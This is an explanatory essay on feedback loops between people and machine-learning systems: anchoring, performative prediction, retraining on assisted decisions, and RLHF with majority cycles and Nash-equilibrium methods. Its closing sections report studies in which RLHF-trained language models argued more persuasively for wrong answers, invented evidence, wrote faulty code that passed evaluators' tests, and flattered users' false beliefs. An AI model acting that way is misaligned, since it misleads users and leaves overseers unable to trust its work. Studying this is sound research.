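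A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe how experienced workers respond to faulty advice. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline use a tool that gives a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. After its introduction in 2016, the tool miscalculated some inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score, though the errors were usually small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the tool had changed workers' decisions, but that workers followed its recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

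De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that people can correct a machine's errors. The decisions support that, but the workers need not have noticed any error, because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. Suppose these suggest a risk of 8 to a worker, the correct score is also 8, and the screen shows 14. If she gives the displayed score a weight of w = 0.35, her judgement ends up at about 10. She departs from the wrong score without suspecting a fault, and she would have agreed with the correct one. Any weight below 1 gives this protection, as long as the person has information that the fault did not affect.

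Whether people mostly over-rely on algorithms or avoid them seems to depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit or reading a medical case, where a correct answer already exists. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts, such as those of sales or students' performance, where every method is bound to make mistakes. They also cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, while people who had to account for their decisions relied on the machine less blindly. People also relied on it less after seeing it repeat the same mistake, and were less averse to an algorithm when they had some control over it.

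However, the division between diagnosis and forecasting comes from comparing separate literatures, and the tasks differ in other ways. A pilot may never notice that an instrument is wrong, whereas a sales manager finds out at the end of the quarter that a forecast was wrong. The division may instead reflect how easily people can see the errors.

### Correcting a machine can make it seem worse

A face-detection experiment supports this reading. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, showed 107 people three rounds of 30 images in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. It was right in 80% of the images each round. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some people in each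 group that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, but it did not.

Participants rated the face-detection system as less accurate in the third round than in the first, although its accuracy had not changed. Automation bias would have been expected to dominate, because finding a face in a photograph is a diagnostic task. Participants who corrected the system's boxes around faces viewed its development more negatively than those who did not. Whether participants believed the system was learning made no significant difference.

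Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors better after spending time correcting them, an availability effect. They state in their abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment the difference in trust was not significant and the difference in perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance. The same group found a firmer result in an earlier study, but the new experiment reused part of that study's data, so it does not independently confirm the result.

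Two further experiments used labels that are partly a matter of opinion. A simple program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some judged the classification, and some could also change the highlighted words and rank them by importance, a ranking that can't be checked against a correct answer. This time the kind of feedback had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and people in every group thought the system was improving, although it was not.

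Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity, since choosing the important words feels more like teaching the machine one's own view than correcting its mistakes. This is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in material, length and difficulty, and the question of what a passage is about has a correct answer. A cleaner comparison would use the same images and tools but ask people to draw boxes around the most attractive part of each photograph.

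Simplifying a 3D model can introduce plain errors, such as holes, but it also involves matters of judgement. An artist who keeps finding holes may think the optimiser is getting worse when it is only failing to improve, and give up. A developer could test this by showing the artist a variant from the second round again in the tenth, without saying so. If the artist rates it lower the second time, their standards or impressions have changed.

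## Retraining on decisions the machine has influenced

A hospital may train a diagnostic model on its doctors' diagnoses, let the doctors consult the model, and then train the next version on the diagnoses they made with its help. This loop is slower than tuning a photograph, since one round can take months, and it pools many people's answers. It also has a ground truth, the patient's actual illness, but establishing it for every case is often too expensive. If seeing the model's output shifts the doctors' judgements towards it, the next model learns some of the previous model's errors.

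### A damage score that corrects itself, or doesn't

To see how such errors can develop, suppose a model scores the damage to cars from 0 to 100, and an insurance assessor corrects its scores. For a certain kind of dent, the correct score is 60, which the assessor would give without help, but the model gives 40. With an anchoring weight of w, she enters (1 − w)y + wm, where y is her own judgement and m is the model's score. The company then retrains the model to give the score she entered. The example uses w = 0.5, which is higher than the weights in the recommender experiments but easy to calculate with. In variations of the example, her own judgement moves 10% of the way towards the displayed score each round, retraining adds an error of 2 points, or both happen.

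| Her own judgement | Retraining | Model's score after 1, 2 and 3 rounds | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 60 | Exact | 50, 55, 57.5 | Model reaches 60 |
| Moves towards the model | Exact | 50, 54, 55.6 | Both settle at 56.7 |
| Fixed at 60 | Adds 2 | 52, 58, 61 | Model settles at 64 |
| Moves towards the model | Adds 2 | 52, 57, 59.2 | Both keep rising |

As long as her own judgement is fixed and retraining is exact, anchoring only delays the correction. Each round multiplies the model's error by w, so even with w = 0.9 the error would eventually disappear.

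When her judgement moves as well, the two meet at

((1 − w) × 60 + 0.1 × 40) / ((1 − w) + 0.1) = 56.7

Here anchoring does lasting damage. A higher w keeps the model wrong for longer, so its scores have more time to change her mind. With w = 0.9, she and the model would both end up at 50, halfway between her original judgement and the model's. The company would probably be pleased with either result, because the disagreement falls from 20 points to zero. Both the assessor and the model are now wrong about the dent, but the company can't tell from the scores or the corrections.

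Retraining errors accumulate even if the person's judgement is fixed. If each round adds an error of 2 points and a share w = 0.5 of the existing error carries over, the model ends up 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 2/(1 − w) = 4 points too high.

With both complications, there is no stable point. The model stays about 3.3 points above the assessor and she moves a tenth of that distance each round, so both scores rise by a third of a point each time. After 100 rounds, she would give the dent 89 and the model would give it 93. Their disagreement stays small and constant, so a company that monitored only disagreement would not detect the rise.

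### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of models that change the data on which developers later retrain them. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes a default more likely.

Suppose 60% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank made no prediction, and each percentage point the bank predicts above 50% raises the actual rate by 0.2 points. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues.) A model trained on the original data predicts 60%. Once the bank acts on this, 62% default. The retrained model predicts 62%, which leads to 62.4%, and further retraining soon brings both figures to 62.5%. The prediction then matches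 the actual default rate, so retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one. In this example, predicting 66.7% gives a slightly lower average squared error (0.233 instead of 0.234), although only 63.3% then default. The error falls because the exaggerated prediction pushes more borrowers into default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error after accounting for its own influence on outcomes. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the borrowers would be better off if the bank used a less accurate model.

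Their main theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the formula that penalises wrong predictions, and it affects how firmly the data determine the best model. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so a value of 0.5 at least halves the distance every round. In the damage example with a fixed y, a one-point change in the model moves the recorded score by w points, and γ/β is 1 for squared error, so the condition becomes w < 1.

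The theorem doesn't cover an assessor whose own judgement changes. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it, but an assessor's response also depends on how earlier scores have influenced them. A score of 55 has a different effect on an assessor who would still give 60 than on one who has come down to 57.

If the influence is too strong or too abrupt, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic app might forecast either a jam or a clear road. When it forecasts a jam, drivers take another route and the road stays clear. The retrained app then forecasts a clear road, so the drivers return and cause a jam, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They also show that even a very weak influence can cause endless alternation if the loss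 has no curvature, because a tiny change in the data then makes the best model jump from one extreme to the other.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can also converge to the worst possible model when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. In the coin example, if there is no underlying pattern but every percentage point by which a prediction differs from 50% moves the actual rate by 0.6 points in the same direction, retraining shrinks any initial difference from 50% by 40% per round, until the model predicts 50% for everyone and half of them default. Its squared error is then 0.25, the highest that any model of this kind can have. A model that predicted certain default for one group and certain repayment for the other would be right 80% of the time, because its predictions would largely bring about the outcomes.

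When the convergence condition fails, there may be several stable points, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the one a model reaches can depend on where it starts. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. Old answers hindered the optimiser in the earlier example because the user had changed her goal, but older data can help here by damping the swings between rounds. Suppose each retraining overcorrects by 20%, so that an error of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing without limit. If the developer instead pools the data from the last two rounds, the errors are 1, −1.2, 0.12, 0.65, −0.46, −0.11, and they continue to shrink towards zero.

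### Following a model's quality from round to round

A bank's prediction changes the outcome itself, whereas a machine's diagnosis changes only what the doctor writes down, not which illness the patient has. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) adapts the theory to cases like diagnosis, where the ground truth is fixed but hidden. In the paper's setup, a company trains each model to match people's latest decisions.

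Their central tool, the collaborative characteristic function, maps a model's quality to the average quality of the decisions people make with its help, both measured against the ground truth. On a graph, the horizontal axis shows the model's quality and the vertical axis shows the quality of people's decisions with the model. The two are equal along the 45-degree line.

Suppose a company deploys a model of quality 70 and people using it reach 80. If retraining copies their decisions perfectly, the next model has quality 80. People using that model may reach 86, and people using the one after may reach 89. Each model is better than the one before as long as the curve lies above the 45-degree line, and improvement stops where the two meet. Where the curve lies below the line, people make the model's answers worse. If their decisions were always 10% worse than the model's, quality would fall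 from 80 to 72, then to about 65, and continue towards zero.

A curve can cross the line several times. For example, people might easily correct a mediocre model but be confused by a bad one, so a company that starts at 60 would climb to 90 while one that starts at 50 would sink to 30. The model matches people's decisions perfectly at either end point. Sühr and colleagues stress that a company without access to the ground truth cannot tell which end point it has reached, or even whether its models are getting better or worse on the way.

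The loop will not necessarily settle at a crossing. For example, people might check a model of quality 60 carefully and produce work of quality 90 with it, but trust a model of quality 90 so completely that their work drops to 60. Even with perfect retraining, the model's quality would then alternate between 60 and 90.

### Packing a knapsack with a machine's help

Sühr and colleagues estimated part of such a curve using a puzzle that a computer can solve optimally. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to choose the most valuable combination that a knapsack could carry. The quality of a solution was its value as a percentage of the best possible value. Packing items at random until the knapsack was full gave about 60%.

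The study had 1,408 participants from the United Kingdom, each of whom solved ten puzzles. The analysis excludes those who reloaded the page or used the back button, leaving 1,289. Some participants worked alone, while others saw a solution from one of six models, whose average solution quality ranged from 72% to 92%.

People who worked alone, under the same bonus scheme as those with a model, achieved 90.9%. Those with the weakest model achieved 89.4%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and those with the strongest achieved 92.6%. People improved the weakest model's solutions by more than 17 points but the strongest model's by only about half a point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a company could start with any of these models and would probably reach a stable point of around 92%.

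A straight line between the weakest and strongest results gives a rough estimate of the speed. On this line, people's results rise by 0.16 points for every point of model quality, so a company that started with the 72% model would have models of about 89.4%, 92.2% and 92.6% after one, two and three retrainings. The slope of 0.16 has the same role as w in the damage example. Because it is small, the starting model hardly matters, and the whole process gains less than two points over people working alone.

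The flat curve would also protect the loop from imperfect retraining. If every new model lost 5% of the quality of the decisions it learned from, the models would settle at about 87%, but people using them would still reach almost 92%.

But the location of the stable point depends on how quality is measured. Sühr and colleagues also counted how often people found the best possible solution. People working alone found it about 20% of the time. By this measure, people improved significantly on all six models, and there was no stable point in the range tested. This measure is more relevant to diagnosis, where a nearly right answer can be useless, than to packing a knapsack, where a solution worth 92% of the maximum may be good enough.

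Participants sometimes submitted the worse of their own solution and the model's, even though the screen displayed the value of both. When the model was better, they followed it more often, but they were also wrong more often when they did not. Always choosing the better solution would have raised the curve and the stable point. It would also rule out a deteriorating path, because the submitted answer could never be worse than the model's. But people can follow this rule only if they know which answer is better, and a doctor who needs the model does not know that.

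Bonuses made little difference to the quality of solutions from people working alone. Everyone in this group received £2.00 if their solutions averaged at least 70%, and some also earned 2, 10 or 20 pence for each further percentage point. Average quality was 89.7% without a bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with one. Sühr and colleagues did not vary the bonus for people who saw a model's solution, so we don't know whether a larger bonus would have made them compare the two values more carefully. The models did not seem to make people lazy, because the time people spent on a puzzle showed no clear pattern across the groups. This counts against the kind of alternation described above, at least for this task.

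Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions rather than participants' answers, because retraining on those answers would have required a new round of experiments for each model. They later checked that models trained on participants' answers covered a wide range of quality, which included the six they had used. This makes the chosen quality levels realistic, but two models of equal quality can make very different mistakes. A model trained on people's answers would probably overlook the same combinations that people overlook, so people would find less to correct. The true curve for retrained models could therefore lie below the measured one and meet the line earlier. The wide range also suggests that retraining can fall well short of copying people's decisions perfectly.

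### Faces that look sadder each time

The knapsack study doesn't show whether people's unaided judgement changes, so it leaves open whether the loop corrects itself slowly or settles on a wrong answer. Glickman and Sharot tested for this change in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) by having people answer before they saw the machine's response.

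Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new groups. The network chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

The network exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers of which 53% were "more sad", it classified every group as "more sad". Random answers contain no information about the faces, so the network could do no better than always give the more common answer, which matched 53% of them. The exaggeration depends on forcing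 the network to choose an answer. If it had output a probability instead, it could have reproduced the 53% unchanged.

Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. In each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials in which the network disagreed. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer about the same faces, also shifted. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, and this rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the sixth and last. By then they had moved about three quarters of the way towards the network's rate of 65%.

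Glickman and Sharot accept that participants may have been perfectly rational to learn from the network, which agreed with the true average emotion 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people who had trained it. But an adviser can be both more accurate and more biased than a person if its remaining errors are all in the same direction, and someone who follows it picks up both the accuracy and the bias.

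The bias did not increase when people replaced the network in the same chain. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and those who worked with them showed no significant change. When the labels were switched, participants who believed the network was a person changed 17% of their answers when it disagreed, compared with 32% for those who believed a person was an AI. The label affected these immediate changes more than the biased answers did, but both contributed to the gradual change in participants' own judgement.

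In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm's answers were about 25 points too high on average, and working with it raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. When 50 people used only this algorithm in a follow-up, the shift reached 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own bias. An accurate algorithm reduced the average size of people's errors in either direction from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased and accurate algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

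The third task used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the question has no definitive correct answer. They obtained the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task, but they ran that replication themselves, as they did the one with the dots.

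These experiments support two of the assumptions behind the endless drift in the damage example: that retraining can add an error in a constant direction, and that people's own judgement can shift the same way. They do not demonstrate the drift, because Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the last group's answers. The experiments also do not establish how long the learned bias lasts. When people judged the faces on their own, their initial bias towards "more sad" faded within a few blocks, so something was correcting it.

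Such a correction can stop the drift. If other evidence moves the assessor's judgement 10% of the way back to 60 each round, she settles at 64 and the model at 68. If it moves her only 1% of the way back, her calculated stable point is 100, the top of the scale. The outcome depends on how often people can compare their judgement with evidence the machine has not influenced.

### Accepting an answer that is close enough

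A loop can settle on a wrong value even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the assessor consistently believes the right score is 60 but doesn't bother to correct scores within 5 points of that. The model's score moves from 40 to 50 and then to 55, which she accepts. Retraining on 55 produces 55 again, so the loop stops there.

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this kind of compromise. In the model, users know what they want and can get it by giving the AI more information, but this takes effort. Users with common tastes accept the default output, those with less common tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves.

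Suppose five people want texts with formality levels of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, and the AI's default is 50. If the people at 40 and 60 accept the default and those at 20 and 80 write their own, the resulting texts are at 20, 50, 50, 50 and 80. The moderate differences disappear, and if a model is trained on these texts, its training data will contain no sign that anyone wanted 40 or 60. Castro and colleagues likewise find that the users who give up most of their individuality have tastes between the most common and the most extreme.

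If developers train the next AI on these outputs, it will underestimate how much users differ. Steering it towards an unusual taste then takes more effort, so more people accept the default and the outputs become even more similar. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenisation "death spiral". Users can slow it down by explaining their preferences in more detail or by giving up on the AI. In Castro and colleagues' model, this sometimes produces cycles in which outputs grow more alike until users react, then diversify.

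The theory assumes that users rationally weigh effort against accuracy, so it does not rely on anchoring or any other error of judgement. A company could easily misread the result, because an accepted default looks the same in the data whether the user wanted exactly that text or merely found it tolerable.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a person and a machine is reassuring if they reached their conclusions separately. In a retrained loop they often did not, because the model has learned from the decisions of that person or of colleagues with the same training. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people treat the machine's advice as independent of what they already know, an error called correlation neglect.

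They measure the shared information with an overlap coefficient λ, the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. If a diagnostic model relies on four test results and the doctor has already considered three of them, λ is 0.75. The expected squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The three τ values are the precision of the information from general background knowledge, the person's own observations and the AI. The first term is the error she would have if the information really were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by the overlap.

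A doctor whose background knowledge and own observations each have a precision of 1 has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 when she works alone. If she then uses a model that has learned to repeat her judgement exactly, so that λ and τ_A are both 1, she gains no new information. But she treats the model's output as a second opinion and so gives her own observations too much weight, which raises her expected squared error to 1/3 + 2/9 ≈ 0.56.

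Advice that contains some new information can also do harm. With λ = 2/3 and a weak AI of precision 0.3, the doctor's error is 0.51, whereas it would be 0.49 if she allowed for the overlap. With the same overlap and an AI of precision 1, the new information outweighs the double counting, and her error falls to 0.48, lower than she or the AI achieves alone. In general, Amin and colleagues find that any AI helps a person who ignores the overlap if less than half of its information overlaps with hers. If more than half overlaps, the AI helps only above a certain precision and makes her decisions worse below it.

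This theory covers a single decision, and Amin and colleagues leave repeated interaction to later work, including the possibility that people learn to recognise the overlap. They argue that λ stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided that each new model draws at random on the same pool of information. Retraining on people's decisions probably breaks that condition. Those decisions reflect the evidence people already use, so a model trained on them may become more accurate mainly by learning what its users know. Its overlap with them would then rise with each round of retraining, and it would agree with them more often, but its agreement would be less informative.

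## Language models trained on human comparisons

A language model is a program that produces text, and most chatbots run on one. Developers fit these models to people's preferences with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines the loops from two earlier examples. People compare variants, as in photo tuning, and the developer retrains the model on their pooled answers, as in the hospital.

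### How comparisons train a model

One round runs as follows.

1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, such as a user's question.
2. Raters pick the answer they think is better.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score r. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, so answers that raters tend to pick get higher scores.
4. The language model writes many more answers, and the developer adjusts it so that its answers score higher.
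5. Raters compare answers from the adjusted model, and the developer updates the reward model.

The reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those the raters compared, so the developer limits how far the language model can move. Step 4 maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

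new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Suppose the starting model gives a detailed answer and a short one equally often, and the detailed one scores 1 point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters pick the detailed answer 73% of the time. The trained model also gives it 73% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.25. Training can thus turn a moderate preference among raters into nearly uniform output.

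Someone tuning a photograph judges every round herself, and the result affects only her. In RLHF, raters see a small sample of answers, and the reward model scores the rest between rounds. Those scores combine the preferences of raters who may want different things, and every user gets the updated model, including those who would have chosen different answers. The developer decides when to stop, whether or not users are satisfied.

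### Three groups and one score

Pooling raters' comparisons can create a contradiction that no individual rater has. Suppose three groups of equal size rank answers A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, as with the teacher's three classrooms. No set of reward scores can represent this majority cycle, and the best fit is again to give all three answers the same score.

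*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show how unstable the result can be. If the first group has 34% of the raters and the others 33% each, A scores slightly higher than B and C. A model that only maximises reward will then always answer A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. If one percentage point of raters moves from the first group to the second, the model will always answer B. The penalty in step 4 reduces this instability. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the trained model in the 34-33-33 case answers A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%.

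Further rounds of training can keep changing the language model's most common answer. Once it mostly answers A, most new comparisons involve A. Raters pick A over B but C over A, so a reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks C first. Once the language model mostly answers C, the new comparisons favour B, and after that A again. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model scores each answer relative to the others in its training data, so the developer has to retrain it whenever the language model changes. When majority preferences form a cycle, each retrained reward model can rank a different answer first.

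### Why self-play goes in circles

Self-play does without a score. The model produces two answers, and the developer makes the preferred one more likely, so the model in effect competes against itself. If a, b and c are the current shares of the three answers, and every majority is two thirds, the chance that each answer beats the model's current output is

A: ½ + (b − c)/6

B: ½ + (c − a)/6

C: ½ + (a − b)/6

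An answer's share grows when its chance of being preferred is above ½ and shrinks when it is below. A model that mostly answers A therefore moves towards C, then towards B, and then back to A.

It also never reaches equal shares if the updates are very small. Suppose each share grows or shrinks at a percentage rate proportional to how far its chance is above or below ½. The three rates add up to zero, so the product a × b × c stays constant. The product is highest when the shares are equal, at 1/27, or about 0.037. A model that starts with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a product of 0.03, so it circles around the equal shares without reaching them. Larger updates of this type reduce the product each time, so the swings widen.

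The average share of each answer still settles at one third. Over a full circle, A's share returns to its starting value, so its growth and decline cancel out. Both depend only on b − c, so b and c must have the same average. The same reasoning applies to the other two answers, so all three averages are equal. A company could use this result by keeping all past versions of the model and picking one at random for each answer, but storing so many large models is expensive.

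### Looking for a mix that nothing beats

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. They then look for a policy (a set of probabilities for the possible answers) that no other policy beats more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

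With three equal groups, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. In the 34-33-33 case, the shares are 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C, so a small change in the raters leads to a small change in the output. Munos and colleagues consider this a better match for people's diverse preferences. This mix treats the groups more equally, but if satisfaction depends only on rank, it doesn't make people happier on average than always answering A, because each answer is the first choice of one group, the second choice of another and the last choice of the third.

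They also add the KL penalty, with weight τ, to both players' payoffs. Without it, if raters like two wordings equally and prefer both to everything else, any mix of the two is an equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty guarantees a single equilibrium by giving each player's payoff a strict curvature.

That solution depends on the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and the raters form three equal groups. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium is 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. With τ = 0.01, it is 34%, 29% and 37%. A strong penalty preserves much of the starting model's imbalance, even though the raters' preferences don't justify it.

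The penalty also makes it possible for the final model to converge, and not only the average. In the Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the model competes against a blend of its current and starting versions. After T updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1))

With τ = 0.1, this limit falls below 0.01 after about 80,000 updates, though the model may reach that level sooner. Munos and colleagues also tested practical versions of the algorithm on text summaries. PaLM 2, a Google language model acting as judge, preferred the best of them to a conventional RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons. They caution that this does not establish which method is better, because the two relied on different learned models of preference.

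*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves a faster convergence rate for the final model than Nash-MD does. Its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so each further digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps, whereas under Nash-MD's guarantee each digit takes ten times as many as the one before. The proof assumes that the model is a table with a separate, adjustable probability for every possible answer, which is not how any real language model works.

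A larger gap separates these theorems from a working loop. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that most existing analyses assume the preference game is fixed and known. They therefore show how quickly an algorithm can compute the equilibrium when the developer already knows how raters would judge every pair. In practice, the developer has to learn this from a limited number of comparisons, and once the model stops producing certain answers, the developer stops getting evidence about them. If raters' preferences also change, so does the equilibrium.

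### Telling cycles from noise and disagreement

These methods matter most if majority cycles are common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that score-based models impose transitivity, which people's feedback may lack. Munos and colleagues show that cycles are possible but do not count them in real data.

A simple count of cycles would be misleading. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and all raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If a dataset contains one judgement for each pair, 13% of such triples will show a cycle, although the underlying preferences contain none. Disagreement between consistent raters can also produce cycles, but only if their rankings conflict in particular ways. If three raters each hold one of the six possible rankings at random, a majority cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. To separate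 noise from disagreement, a developer would need to collect judgements from many raters for each pair and ask some of them the same question twice.

Inconsistency among raters appears to be a serious problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so hiring more raters of the same kind would not average it out. Some of the removed raters may have held unusual views that they expressed badly, in which case the filter also removed real disagreement. These figures do not measure how often cycles occur, but they suggest that a developer who finds a cycle should first check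 whether the raters would give the same answers again.

### Wrong answers that look right

Even if all raters agree, they can only reward what they can see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to detect. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one.

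| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and contained more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests evaluators wrote. One faulty program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

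Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training setup. The code shortened the stories, and because of the cuts, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

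They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. The 2024 result therefore depended on the model or other details of the setup as well as the missing text.

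Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human evaluation. The newer model's arguments may also have become more convincing when it had to guess, since a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. The 2024 study still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers normally make sure the model can read the text it is asked about. The results fit the narrower claim that training on approval favours persuasion when neither the model nor its judge has the information to establish the truth.

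*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar conflict between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received the top rating for user satisfaction rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### How a slight taste for agreement grows

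Raters may also reward an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to confirm a user's view even when the view is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts two cases. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that raters in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model excessively flattering.

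Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. Suppose also that raters slightly favour agreement, picking an agreeing answer over a correction 62% of the time, so that the agreeing answer scores 0.5 points higher. The formula from step 4 then raises the share of agreeing answers to 40% with β = 0.5 and to 65% with β = 0.25.

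Training can make a model agree with users more often even when agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 4. Agreeing answers average 0.4, so raters appear to favour corrections. With a very strong penalty (β = 10), training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 19%. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), training raises it from 20% to 37%, because stronger optimisation gives more weight to the few highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen, so a developer who finds no increase in flattery after light training cannot assume that heavier training will not cause one.

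In their computational experiments, agreeing and correcting answers often received different rewards, and these differences shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. The theory takes the rater's bias as given, but the size of that bias probably depends on who is rating. A paid rater can check somebody else's claim about history without caring whether it is true, whereas a user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up may herself hold the false belief it supports. Chandna and colleagues similarly note that commercial models have learned to mislead people when developers optimised for users' feedback, but that the evidence is weaker for ordinary training with hired raters.

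### Raters who consult a language model

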